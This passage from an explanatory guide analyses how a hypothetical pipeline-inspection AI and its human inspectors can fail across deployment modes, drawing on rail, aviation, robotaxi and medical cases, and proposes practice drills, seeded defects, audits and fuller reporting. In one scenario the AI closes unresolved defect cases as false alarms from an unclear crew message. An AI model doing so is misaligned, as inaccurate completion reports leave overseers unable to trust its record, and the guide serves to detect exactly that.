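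In a letter about the railways' original request (U.S. Senate, 2025), a group of senators objected even to this reduction, arguing that it would mean fewer inspections for every kind of track fault in exchange for possibly better inspection of some. They quoted the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which had written that automated inspections miss hazards that people can detect and should not replace an inspector on the track.

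The NTSB's remark came from its investigation of a 2021 derailment in Montana that killed three passengers, according to the NTSB's *Derailment of Amtrak Passenger Train 7 on BNSF Railway Track*. The inspector's workload had probably kept him from examining the area on foot beforehand, the Daily Herald's *Investigators say poor track conditions caused deadly 2021 Empire Builder derailment* reports. But the accident also supports the case for automation. The Independent's *Montana train derailment report renews calls for automated systems* quotes the board's conclusion that the existing inspection process was unlikely to have detected the faults, and that autonomous monitoring could help.

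### Autonomous mode

In autonomous mode, the pipeline AI orders the excavation, reads the crew's message and closes the case. Suppose it flags a real defect under a field, and the crew writes "Attended site. Waterlogged, nothing exposed", meaning that they could not reach the pipe. The AI interprets this as "no defect exposed", records a false alarm and closes the case, which the dashboard shows as resolved within two days.

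If this happens to 10 of the 160 real defects that the AI flags, the annual report will list 150 repairs, 250 false alarms and no open cases. The crews know that some fields were too wet to dig, but nobody asks them. If the vendor trains the next version on closed cases, the training data will also include ten images of real defects labelled as sound pipe. The earliest sign is a closed case with no photograph, depth measurement or other evidence beyond what the AI wrote.

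A supervisor who reads only the AI's summaries won't see that sign. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) describes a level of automation for nuclear plants at which the AI must give the human supervisor summaries of its actions. The supervisor would then depend partly on the AI's account when deciding whether to overrule it.

The inspectors on call see only the images the AI could not classify, about 100 a year, or ten each. Most are blurred or odd, so the inspectors gradually lose their sense of what ordinary pipe looks like. The first signs may be slower answers and more replies of "can't tell".

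### AI-off mode

Air traffic control in Britain had a manual fallback when the software that processes flight plans stopped working on 28 August 2023. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to two places on or near one flight's route, Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France, that share the code DVL. The software mistook one for the other and shut itself down, as designed, to avoid passing bad data to controllers. The backup system then received the same flight plan and did the same. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds.

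Staff could still enter flight plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 in a busy period. NATS, the air traffic company, had provided terminals and trained people for the normal task of correcting the few plans that the software rejected. The control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals. The one at Prestwick had terminals too, but its staff had no training in entering full plans. The Independent reports that the engineer on duty was at home and took 90 minutes to reach the site.

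The review considered the fallback satisfactory for safety because nobody reported a safety incident directly caused by the failure. Air traffic managers could hold aircraft on the ground until staff could cope. The failure still affected more than 700,000 people. A pipeline company can lower the pressure or shut a section while it catches up, but corrosion continues in the meantime.

Suppose the pipeline AI is off for three months, and about 2,500 images arrive containing about 50 defects. The emergency plan dates from the shadow trial and assumes ten inspectors who find 85% of defects. After some years in approval mode, there may be only three inspectors, and they may find only 60%.

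| Defects found, out of 50 | Inspectors in practice (85%) | Inspectors out of practice (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten inspectors read all 2,500 images | 43 | 30 |
| Three inspectors read 750 images | 13 | 9 |

These figures assume that the inspectors keep their old pace and open the images in random order. In this example, the staff cuts do more damage than the loss of skill, so refresher training for the three remaining inspectors would recover only about four defects. The problem is visible in the first week, when about 190 images arrive and the inspectors read 58.

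The quarterly report could make the outage look like an improvement. Crews normally repair about 40 defects a quarter, but inspectors have now found only nine. Unless the report also gives the number of unread images, a reader may conclude that the pipe is in better condition.

### Expansion after good reports

A change of mode needs its own analysis, because evidence from the old mode may not apply to the new one. In 2018, for example, the FRA approved trials on American railways that combined automated measurement with fewer visual inspections. FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* reports that a BNSF trial cut the rate of geometry defects by 63%. According to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, the railways say that safety improved in long trials even when people inspected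 the track only twice a month, and they asked to make twice a month the minimum.

The 63% covers only the faults that the equipment measures. According to the FRA's letter, several railways also never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum during the trials. Their results came from automated measurement plus full human inspection, so they can't show what happens with less human inspection. The FRA allowed one inspection a week and ruled that a railway that doesn't reduce its inspections can't use its data to argue that reductions are safe.

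The FRA requires railways to return to the old inspection schedule the following week if the equipment finds more than two defects per 100 miles, or more than 0.1 of the serious kind. The railways had wanted to be able to miss these targets for two months first. The FRA also forbids them to lower the speed limit just before a measuring run and raise it again afterwards without repairs. Slower trains can safely use rougher track, so a lower limit would reduce the number of defects counted.

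This safeguard relies on the equipment's own measurements, so types of fault that the equipment does not measure won't trigger it. The FRA can partly compensate by running its own measuring vehicles and comparing its inspectors' reports with the railways'. The conditions include training but no minimum number of inspectors, so a railway could halve its staff and then have to double its inspections within a week.

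Large railways started using the waiver between spring and August 2026, according to the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *Automated track inspection goes national*, which favours the technology. The FRA plans to review the first year's results before considering further cuts.

Expanding to new sites needs the same care. McDermid notes in *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations* that an autonomous system may come with a general safety justification that people have to adapt to each site. If the pipeline company wants to move to autonomous mode because approval mode went well, the analyst should ask how many errors the inspectors corrected, since nobody will correct them in autonomous mode.

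### Sudden handover to people

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver but sometimes request human confirmation of a decision. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but may request confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, and so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars added to the traffic jams while they waited for an answer, and Waymo temporarily paused the service.

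Waymo had introduced these checks during its early deployment and, by its own account, was still adapting them to its current scale. Waymo's "fleet response" team answers such questions, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A company can't size such a team by the average number of requests if one event can make every vehicle send a request at the same time. The pipeline AI normally passes two images a week to the inspectors on call, but a storm that muddied the camera lens could leave it unable to classify 300 in a week.

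A handover can also stop halfway. Mascherona and colleagues used STPA to list ways a transfer of control between a person and an AI could go wrong. For example, a person may take over without knowing the state of the plant, or the AI may stop monitoring before the person has taken over. They cite a 2010 incident at the Arkansas Nuclear One plant, where the transfer of a control rod from automatic to manual control was incomplete and the reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds.

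At the pipeline company, an incomplete handover would be slower and harder to see. Suppose the AI crashes after it has received 300 images but read only 120. Its log shows all 300 as received, so the inspectors start with the next batch and nobody reads the other 180. The earliest sign is a difference between the number of images the camera took and the number with a result from either the AI or a person.

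### Partial failure

The kidney model's failure was obvious because it flagged every kidney. An AI that flags too little is harder to catch. Suppose the camera supplier changes how it compresses images, and the pipeline AI now flags 25 images per thousand instead of 40. The inspectors still receive flags every week, so nobody switches to AI-off mode. Managers may even welcome the drop as a sign of pipe in better condition or fewer false alarms.

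The air traffic software, by contrast, shut down completely, which caused great disruption but made it obvious that the software had stopped. The analyst should ask how far the pipeline AI's results could deteriorate before someone withdrew it, and who would have the authority to do so. The analyst should also investigate a sudden change in the rate of flags just after a change to the camera, the software or the pipe coating, even if the new rate looks better.

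### Drift into routine acceptance

Operators who approve an AI's outputs can come to accept them routinely. A pipeline inspector might spend ten minutes on each flag in the first month, but two years later confirm 20 in the last five minutes of his shift. The company has then in practice moved to autonomous mode without analysing the hazards, because nobody planned the change.

Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in the decisions they accept. How long an inspector takes is also worth recording. A quick decision isn't necessarily careless, since an obvious defect takes only seconds to recognise, but it is more worrying if the inspector spends no longer on doubtful flags than on obvious ones.

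### From a good report to a leak

The events leading to the pipeline company's accident begin in its first year of approval mode. Crews dig only where inspectors confirm the AI's flags, so they find 160 defects but none of the ones the AI missed. As a result, the safety report to the board gives the AI's sensitivity as 100% instead of 80%.

In the second year, the board asks why the company needs ten inspectors for 400 images, and the manager keeps three. One of the seven who leave had examined the first pipes with the new coating and knew what corrosion looks like under it.

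In March of the third year, the vendor withdraws the AI for three months to repair a security flaw. Each of the three inspectors receives about 280 images a month, compared with the old pace of 83. They start with the river crossings. One inspector, who joined after the AI arrived, notices a faint ripple in the new coating at a crossing. He has never seen corrosion under this coating because the AI does not flag it. There is no experienced colleague left to ask. He checks the records and finds that the AI has never flagged this crossing. According to the board's report, the AI finds every defect, so he concludes that the ripple is harmless and records no defect.

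The AI returns in June and reads the images from the outage. It does not flag the crossing either, so the records show that a person and an AI both examined it and agreed. The pipe leaks into the river in September.

The false sensitivity figure contributed to the leak twice, first by justifying the staff cuts and then by settling the inspector's doubt. An investigator who stopped at the inspector's entry would miss this and blame his mistake. Each step has a documented parallel, but no real case includes every step.

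| Step in the invented accident | Documented parallel | How the parallel differs |
|---|---|---|
| Managers calculate sensitivity only from flagged cases | Many published studies of medical tests had the same bias | The studies concerned diagnosis, not inspection |
| The company relies less on people after good results | The Federal Railroad Administration halved the minimum number of visual inspections | The reduction was smaller than the railways wanted, and the old schedule can return |
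| The fallback team is too small for the whole task | The Civil Aviation Authority review found terminals and trained staff for corrections only | Holding aircraft on the ground kept traffic safe |
| An outage sends a surge of work to a few people | Waymo had a backlog of requests from its cars | A power cut caused the surge, and the AI was still running |
| An overloaded inspector does not examine a fault closely | The Daily Herald reports that workload probably prevented an inspection on foot | The NTSB thought the existing process unlikely to have found the faults anyway |

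### The completed hazard records

The pipeline company's records use the same fields as the refuse lorry's. The data auditor works outside the inspection department, so a flattering figure does not improve the auditor's own results. The times are first estimates.

| Mode or change, and hazard | Cause | Time to appear | Earliest sign | Control | Owner | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, skill: no newcomers learn the work | Company expects the AI to replace them | Next recruitment round | Unfilled trainee post | Recruit as usual during the trial | Head of inspection | End of trial |
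| Shadow, reporting: trial overstates the AI's accuracy | Selected or easy images | First trial report | Trial images differ from live ones in coating, blur or share of defects | Include all live images | Data auditor | Monthly |
| Advisory, skill: inspectors search less | Marks draw their attention | Days or weeks | Less time on unmarked images | Regular reading without marks | Head of inspection | After one month, then quarterly |
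| Advisory, reporting: figures leave out defects that everyone missed | Inspectors see the marks before they answer | First annual report | No record of answers given before the marks appeared | Record unaided answers for a sample | Data auditor | Quarterly |
| Approval, skill: inspectors can't find what the AI misses | They see only flagged images | Months | Nobody has opened an unflagged image this month | Practice on full sets of images | Head of inspection | After three months, then every six |
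| Approval, reporting: real defects count as false alarms | Crews do not dig at rejected flags | First wrong rejection | Inspectors' rejection rates differ widely | Check a sample of rejected flags | Data auditor | Quarterly |
| Autonomous, skill: inspectors on call can't judge ordinary pipe | They see only images the AI can't classify | Months | Slower answers, more "can't tell" | Regular turns at reading ordinary images | Head of inspection | Quarterly |
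| Autonomous, reporting: AI closes unresolved cases | AI infers the result from a message | First unclear message | Closed case without outside evidence | Require the crew's photograph and measurement | Data auditor | Monthly |
| AI-off, skill: staff can't handle all the images | Team sized and trained for 400 flags | First week of an outage | More images arrive than staff can read | Outage drills, minimum team size | Operations director | Every six months and before any staff cut |
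| AI-off, reporting: fewer finds look like better pipe | Report leaves out unread images | First report after the AI stops | Finds fall as the backlog grows | Report unread images next to defects | Data auditor | Weekly during an outage |
| Expansion: evidence does not fit the new mode | Results come from a mode with more human checking | On the day of the change | No count of errors that people corrected | Trial with the proposed level of checking | Operations director | Before each expansion |
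| Sudden handover: some images get no reading | AI and inspectors each assume that the other has read them | Same day | Fewer results than images taken | Match every image to a result | Shift supervisor | After each handover |
| Partial failure: AI misses more but keeps running | Change to camera, software or coating | Same day | Sudden change in the rate of flags | Test on known images after each change | Data auditor | After each change |
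| Drift: approval becomes routine | Time pressure, or long experience of correct flags | Months | Doubtful flags take no longer than obvious ones | Known false flags in normal work | Head of inspection | Monthly |

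## Keeping skills in practice and reports accurate

The pipeline company's hazard records describe each control in only a few words, such as "outage drills" or "record unaided answers for a sample". Every control takes time or money, and people can carry out any of them superficially. To choose between them, the company needs to know which cause each one acts on and how strong the evidence is that it works.

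### Scheduled unaided work

The most direct remedy for skill decay is to have people regularly do the work without the AI. Airlines have long experience of this. *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), notes that pilots fly by hand for only a small part of their flight time, usually at takeoff and landing. The FAA advises airlines to let them do so more often on ordinary flights, at least occasionally for a whole departure or arrival. The captain decides case by case, considering the weather, the traffic and the crew's experience. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them, so it offers no figure that another industry could copy.

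EASA is more cautious. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), it encourages manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights, but wants airlines to assess the conditions carefully first. Neither document is binding. *Pilots*, a rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), is binding but covers only simulator training. It requires airline pilots to practise tasks such as flying an instrument arrival by hand and coping with unreliable airspeed readings at least every 24 months.

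Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that 30% of the training managers and chief pilots surveyed at 23 airlines admitted knowing little about their pilots' manual proficiency. Respondents commented that many airlines discourage or forbid manual flying on ordinary flights, that less experienced pilots practise least, and that pilots avoid practising for fear that a deviation will show up in the airline's flight data. The survey was small and these comments are opinions, but the fear is understandable. EASA recommends using the same data to monitor how manual flying affects precision, so airlines have to collect it without making pilots afraid to practise. A pipeline inspector would have a similar reason to avoid practice if his unaided readings counted towards his bonus.

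In medicine, Health Education England's *The risk of deskilling* advises the National Health Service that it may be appropriate to handle some cases manually. This would preserve clinicians' skills and let hospitals compare the AI with human performance on current cases. The advice, last reviewed in April 2023, does not suggest what proportion of cases to handle this way.

The evidence for unaided work is mostly indirect. In *Flying the Needles*, recent practice predicted pilots' precision better than total experience did, but this does not show how much practice is enough. The main drawback of unaided work is that it takes longer. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, readers took a median of 6 seconds per case without AI and 3 seconds with it, although two of the six readers were no faster with it. Unaided work adds more time in approval mode, because inspectors would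 otherwise not open most of the images.

### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

In advisory mode, the software can hide the AI's marks until inspectors have recorded their own answers. This addresses automation bias and keeps inspectors searching for defects themselves. Health Education England likewise suggests considering whether to "blind" clinicians to the AI's output while they make their own assessment.

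Having an AI explain its answers protects only weakly against automation bias, though designers often try this. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, cites a randomised study in which a systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With explanations, the loss was 9.1 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

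Having people decide before they see the AI's advice has worked better. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this in clinical imaging and found that people relied less on wrong AI advice, as an earlier experiment had also found. The gain in overall accuracy can be small, however. In another experiment the paper cites, people who had to record a provisional prediction did only marginally better.

The technique has drawbacks. *Who Goes First?* cites evidence that interfaces designed to make people think harder also slow decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three such designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations.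 They failed particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the most inclined to accept the AI's answer.

These experiments measured decisions over a short period, so they support deciding first as a remedy for automation bias but don't show that it preserves skill over years. In daily use, a hurried inspector could enter "clean" for every image and wait for the AI's marks. The company can detect this by comparing first and final answers to find inspectors who keep changing "clean" to match the AI.

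In approval mode, the inspector knows that the AI has flagged every image he receives, so the company has to mix in unflagged images as well as hide the marks. Stein, who writes about reviews of nuclear safety, recommends an independent first assessment only where an undetected AI error would be serious enough to justify the cost. The pipeline company might require one for river crossings but not for pipe in an empty field.

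### Injected faults and AI-off drills

Scheduled practice on ordinary cases does little to prepare people for a malfunctioning AI. Sellen and Horvitz describe how flight instructors address this by injecting faults into simulator sessions, so that pilots learn to diagnose problems as well as fly by hand. Stein, citing a systematic review of automation bias, reports that aviation training reduces the bias but does not eliminate it, and that exposing people to deliberate failures reduces it more than only warning them that failures are possible.

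Pilots can learn to pass a familiar exercise without getting better at handling an unfamiliar fault. The FAA warns that many hand-flown exercises are so well known and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's skill in other situations. Casner and colleagues suspected the same of airline training on puzzling instrument readings. The FAA suggests adding unexpected scenarios, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without automatic thrust, steering guidance or help from air traffic control.

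The pipeline company can build a cheap simulator from old images. A trainer could take one month's images, remove half of the AI's correct flags to imitate misses caused by a change of camera, and ask the inspectors whether anything is wrong and why. The trainer would have to invent a different fault each time.

Aircraft simulators are expensive and can be scarce. EASA's *Safety Issue Report* (2021), on skills lost during the pandemic, notes that organisations trying to increase training lacked simulators and instructors, and that the instructors' own knowledge may have eroded. According to Halldale, the consultant who presented the airline survey also considers simulators too forgiving, because they leave out fatigue and much of the surprise of a real flight.

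An AI-off drill tests the whole operation, including staff numbers, access to equipment and the old procedures. The eCFR's *Control room management*, a binding US rule for pipeline control rooms, requires something close to such a drill. Pipeline operators must test their internal communication plan for running the pipeline manually, and any backup control system, at least once each calendar year, with no more than 15 months between tests. The rule also requires team exercises and either simulator or tabletop training in recognising abnormal conditions. But an operator could apparently pass the communication test without anyone running the pipeline by hand.

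A drill also needs an AI that people can switch off. CISA and its partners advise companies to agree with vendors on the conditions for disabling AI features, and to keep control over disabling them. Stein adds that the data, traditional tools and manual procedures must remain available.

The pipeline company could switch off the AI for one week without warning. About 190 images would arrive that week, and the company could count how many its inspectors read and how many of the known defects in those images they found. The AI would read the same images after the drill, so a defect the inspectors missed would wait no more than a few extra days. The drill would be of little use if the manager chose a quiet week and brought in a retired inspector to help.

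### Protected work for newcomers

These measures help people keep a skill they already have, but newcomers must first acquire it, and a faulty AI can mislead them more easily. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

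*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern in a small study, in which nine readers assessed brain scans from 20 cases. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

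Both studies show that inexperienced people need protection, but neither tested a way to provide it. The best evidence on how to do so comes from the Turkish mathematics experiment, in which hints avoided the harm that ready-made answers caused. A new inspector could therefore start without the AI, reading images for which the company knows the correct answer and discussing each mistake with a teacher the same day. Later, the AI could point to a region of the image without naming the defect.

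This takes time from both the newcomer and the teacher, and a manager with a backlog will be tempted to use that time for other work. Practice may also go to whoever already has the most responsibility. The FAA warns that on long flights with extra pilots, some pilots get few chances to fly by hand, and it asks airlines to give them regular turns at the controls. This is another reason for the pipeline company to count each person's practice separately.

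### A practice budget for the pipeline inspectors

Suppose the company keeps its ten inspectors in approval mode and has each of them read 100 images a year without the AI, drawn at random from the year's 10,000. That is a tenth of the 1,000 images each inspector read before the AI arrived. If those 1,000 filled a year, the practice takes each inspector about five weeks, and the whole team's practice costs as much as one full-time inspector. A manager used to 40 flagged images per person will see the 100 practice images as a large increase.

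The 100 images restore some practice in searching, but they contain only about two real defects, which is too few to measure skill. An inspector who normally finds 90% of defects would find both 81% of the time, while one who normally finds only 60% would still find both 36% of the time.

The company can add *seeded defects*, images of known defects that it mixes in with the others. If an inspector finds a share p of n seeded defects, the 95% margin of error is roughly

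1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 50 seeded defects and a detection rate of 90%, the margin of error is plus or minus 8.3 percentage points. A more exact method gives a range from 79% to 96%, so even 50 defects are too few to distinguish a good inspector from an excellent one.

| Plan for each inspector, per year | Images | Share of old workload | Images with a defect | What the company can measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
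| 100 ordinary images | 100 | 10% | 2% | Almost nothing |
| 100 ordinary images and 5 seeded defects | 105 | 10.5% | 7% | The team's average, within about 8 points |
| 100 ordinary images and 50 seeded defects | 150 | 15% | 35% | Each inspector's rate, within about 8 points |
| 50 seeded defects among 450 clean images | 500 | 50% | 10% | The same, in conditions closer to a real search |

The plan with five seeded defects per inspector is the best value for routine use. If each inspector gets different defects, the team reads a total of 50, and hardly anyone will notice the extra images. The plan with 50 per inspector costs only a little more, but it makes defects almost as common as they are among the images the AI flags, so it gives less practice in searching long runs of clean pipe. The company could reserve it for assessing an individual inspector, for example before relying on that person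 in an outage.

The company can also divide the practice unevenly. If one of the ten is a newcomer, he could read 550 ordinary images while the other nine read 50 each. The total would still be 1,000, but the newcomer would see about 11 real defects instead of two.

Nobody has shown that 100 images a year are enough to preserve the skill, so this is the kind of quota the FAA advises against. It does less harm here than in a cockpit because inspectors can practice when work is quiet, but the company should treat the number as a first guess and raise it if the team's detection rate falls.

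### When the AI does better than people

In the pipeline example, practised inspectors working alone find 85% of defects and the AI finds 80%, so unaided reading doesn't make the pipe less safe. If the AI is better than the inspectors, unaided practice on live cases exposes somebody to a worse result to maintain the inspector's skill.

Medicine may already have reached this point in some tasks. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* estimated what would have happened in Germany if radiologists had not read the 56.7% of examinations that the AI tagged as normal. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group (interval 4.9% to 29.9%), and doctors would have recalled 15% fewer women for further tests. Radiologists did in fact read those examinations, and a higher detection rate doesn't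 necessarily mean fewer deaths. But a woman could reasonably object if the clinic read her scan without AI to keep a radiologist in practice.

One argument for unaided work is that it helps inspectors find more defects during an outage. Suppose a new version of the pipeline AI finds 95% of defects. The 1,000 practice images contain 20 defects, of which the AI would find 19 and practised inspectors 17, so unaided reading misses two more defects a year. In the three-month outage described earlier, ten practised inspectors would find 43 defects, compared with 30 for ten who were out of practice. If the practice accounts for that whole difference, it leads inspectors to find 13 more defects per outage, which justifies the extra misses if such an outage happens at least once every six and a half years. However, the people near the pipe in a normal year may not be the ones who benefit, and the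 argument works only if inspectors can't get the practice in a safer way, which they often can.

| Alternative | Who may get a worse result | What people practise | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nobody | Past or invented cases | Time away from live work | People know it is practice, and old cases may not resemble new ones |
| Double reading, with one person working unaided | Nobody, if the company follows up what either reading finds | The whole task, on live cases | A second reading and more false alarms | The second reader may see the first answer |
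| Delayed display | Nobody, if the AI's answer comes in time | The whole task, on live cases | More time per case | Hasty first answers |

Simulation suits image reading better than flying, because people can practise on old images, which are as real as new ones. Simulation is the only acceptable choice for the refuse lorry, whose crew should practise in the yard with a dummy instead of a real loader standing behind the lift.

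*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested an AI as the first of two readers of mammograms from 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer. The second readers, all radiologists, could accept, dismiss or add to the first reader's marks. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion when it came from the AI as when it came from a person, so automation bias is not inevitable. But the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers. At the cancer rate of ordinary screening, the clinic would have recalled 20.8% of women with the AI reading first and 16.8% with a person reading first. The second readers also got little practice in searching unaided because they started from the first reader's marks; to get that practice, they would have to read the mammograms independently.

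Delayed display is the best option for the pipeline company. The inspectors find 17 of the 20 defects on their own. Once the AI shows its marks, they will probably find at least the 19 it would have found alone, provided they don't reject its correct marks. This requires time to reconsider. The pipeline company can wait until the afternoon, but in a colonoscopy the AI would have to show its marks before the doctor had withdrawn the camera. Where delay isn't possible, organisations should try simulation first. If they still want unaided work on live cases, they should limit it to cases where a miss would do little harm, and they should tell the people affected.

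### Checking outcomes independently

To keep its reports accurate, the company needs evidence from people who have no stake in how good the AI looks. The data auditor could check the repair records by visiting a random sample of sites or sending a crew from another district. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other sources, including vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

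Adding a second signature may achieve little. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had not flagged, perhaps because each member assumed that another had checked. People who felt personally accountable made fewer errors, and merely following a procedure was less protective. The company should name one person for each check and record what that person looked at. The check fails if that person only reads the AI's summary, which takes much less effort than visiting the site but produces the same signature.

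The maintenance agent needs a rule for when a job is complete. At the pumping station, the software could refuse to close the relief valve's work order until a position switch shows that the isolating valve is open. The agent could then no longer infer success from the paperwork. The switch can also be wrong, or a technician may have typed in a value during the repair and forgotten to remove it. The control room rule already covers both problems. Under it, operators must check displays against the equipment in the field whenever they add or move equipment that affects safety. Every month, they must also identify safety-related readings that have had manual values, or alarms that have been off, for longer than the work required. An agent that closes work orders should have to consult the resulting list.

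Seeded cases can test the agent as well as the inspectors. Once a month, the auditor could submit an order for a dummy valve with one certificate missing and check whether the agent closes the order. Stein recommends blind tests with inserted errors for human reviewers, and suggests that a falling detection rate may be an early sign of automation bias. These tests stop working if people or software learn to recognise the seeded cases, for instance by an old camera's file format.

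### One set of images for practice and audit

The random audit of unflagged images takes less work if the company combines it with practice, as Health Education England proposes. About 960 of the 1,000 practice images are unflagged, the same number as in the 10% audit described earlier.

But this audit, like any done by rereading, depends on the inspectors' skill. If they are out of practice and find only 60% of the AI's misses, the company will on average estimate 24 misses instead of 40, and the AI will appear to have improved.

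Seeded defects can correct this. If the inspectors also find 60% of the seeds, the company divides 24 by 0.6 and gets 40 again. This works only if the seeds are about as hard to see as the defects the AI misses. The company should therefore use past misses as seeds and still dig at some of the places inspectors call clean.

### Reporting what nobody knows

An annual report based on accurate records can still mislead if it leaves out denominators and unknowns. For example, it could omit that crews could not reach ten of the defects the AI flagged that year, and that five of the repairs have no photograph or measurement.

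| Subject | Misleading report | Fuller report |
|---|---|---|
| Images | All 400 flags investigated | 10,000 images taken and 400 flagged; 960 of the other 9,600 audited, 8,640 opened by nobody |
| Excavations | 150 defects, 250 false alarms | 150 defects, 240 stretches of sound pipe, 10 places not reached |
| Repairs | 150 completed | 145 confirmed at the pipe, 5 unconfirmed |
| Missed defects | None recorded | 4 found by the audit and repaired; about 40 estimated in all (11 to 102) |
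| Open cases | 0 | 15 |

The fuller report takes little extra work once the company has the audit and the site checks. It can still be inaccurate if a manager has a target for the number of open cases, because the easiest way to meet it is to close cases without evidence. The report will also look worse than the previous year's even if the pipe's condition hasn't changed. The company should explain the change in reporting to the board and regulator in advance, and state that it can't recalculate the previous year's missed-defect figure because nobody audited the unflagged images that year.

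## Deciding whether to start, continue or change a deployment

Tests and honest reports achieve little unless somebody has to act on them. A pipeline manager who learns that inspectors now find 60% of defects instead of 85% can order more practice, bring back full reading or wait for next year's figure. Waiting is the easiest choice at the time. The company can make it harder to wait by deciding in advance what it must know before it changes the deployment mode, and which results will require it to change back.

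### Five steps, in order

The company needs a baseline of its inspectors' unaided skill, a way to check outcomes independently of the AI, an analysis of every deployment mode, a demonstration that people can carry on without the AI, and limits at which it will scale back or stop the deployment. The baseline comes first because nobody can measure it once the AI has changed how inspectors work. The demonstration then uses the inspectors' detection rate, and the limits depend on how much work people could take over.

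| Step | Evidence that should satisfy a reviewer | What commonly passes for it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill baseline | Each inspector's unaided results on images of known pipe, from before the AI went live | Training certificates, years of experience |
| Independent check of outcomes | Excavation or ultrasonic results for a sample of flagged and unflagged places | A high rate of agreement between inspectors and the AI |
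| Analysis of each mode | Hazard records for all five modes, with owners and review dates | A test report on the AI software |
| Recovery without the AI | Images read and defects found in an unannounced drill | A contingency plan with a list of names |
| Limits | Numbers, actions and a named person with authority to act, all fixed before the results came in | A promise to monitor performance |

A training certificate shows only that someone once passed a course, not what they can find in an unmarked image today. A reviewer can learn a lot by asking to see a test that somebody failed, since a company that has none probably sets easy tests.

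Companies also offer organisational charts as evidence of human oversight, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. IAPP would instead look for a named reviewer, a description of what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and who is told next, and a record of what happened when the AI behaved abnormally.

A reviewer should decide how much evidence to demand based on what the company claims its people contribute. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to reduce harm. People can take over when the AI fails, catch its errors, or work with it to do better than either could alone. The pipeline company meets the most demanding standard in advisory mode, where inspectors and AI together find 180 defects a year, compared with 170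 for the inspectors alone and 160 for the AI alone. In approval mode they find at most 160, so the inspectors save the crews some digging but find no extra defects. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so, and an inspector who never sees an unflagged image is in that position.

A company that can't complete the first four steps should stay in shadow mode, where it can do most of the work those steps require. A company that has already run the AI for two years without a baseline can't find out how much skill its inspectors have lost. It can still test whether they are good enough for an outage, which matters more when deciding whether to continue.

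### Working out the recovery capacity

Suppose that after some years in approval mode the company has four inspectors instead of ten. Each can still read 1,000 images a year, so they can read 4,000 of the 10,000 that arrive. During an outage, 60% of the images go unread even if no one has lost any skill. If the four still find 85% of the defects in the images they read, they find 34% of all defects, but this falls to 24% if they are out of practice and find only 60% of the defects in those images.

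Whether this is acceptable depends on how long the pipe can wait. Let V be the number of images that arrive in a year, C the number the team can read, and W the number of days an image can safely wait. If inspectors read the images in order of arrival, then after an outage of D days the oldest unread image has waited D × (1 − C/V) days. The longest tolerable outage is therefore

D = W / (1 − C/V)

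The table assumes that an engineer has set W at 60 days and that the AI clears the backlog on the day it returns.

| Inspectors | Images unread after three months | Longest tolerable outage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | No limit |
| 8 | 500 | 300 days |
| 6 | 1,000 | 150 days |
| 4 | 1,500 | 100 days |
| 3 | 1,750 | 86 days |

A three-month outage would need at least four inspectors, and four would only just get through it if they still read images as fast as they did before the AI was introduced. Nobody has checked their pace since then. If each now reads only 700 images a year, four inspectors could cover an outage of only 83 days, and the plan would fail. A one-week drill could test this. About 190 images would arrive, and four inspectors would read about 77 of them at the old pace or 54 at the slower one.

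The company can improve the result without hiring anyone, for example by reading images of river crossings first or arranging to borrow inspectors from a neighbouring operator. It also needs to test these arrangements in a drill.

### When stopping is worse than continuing

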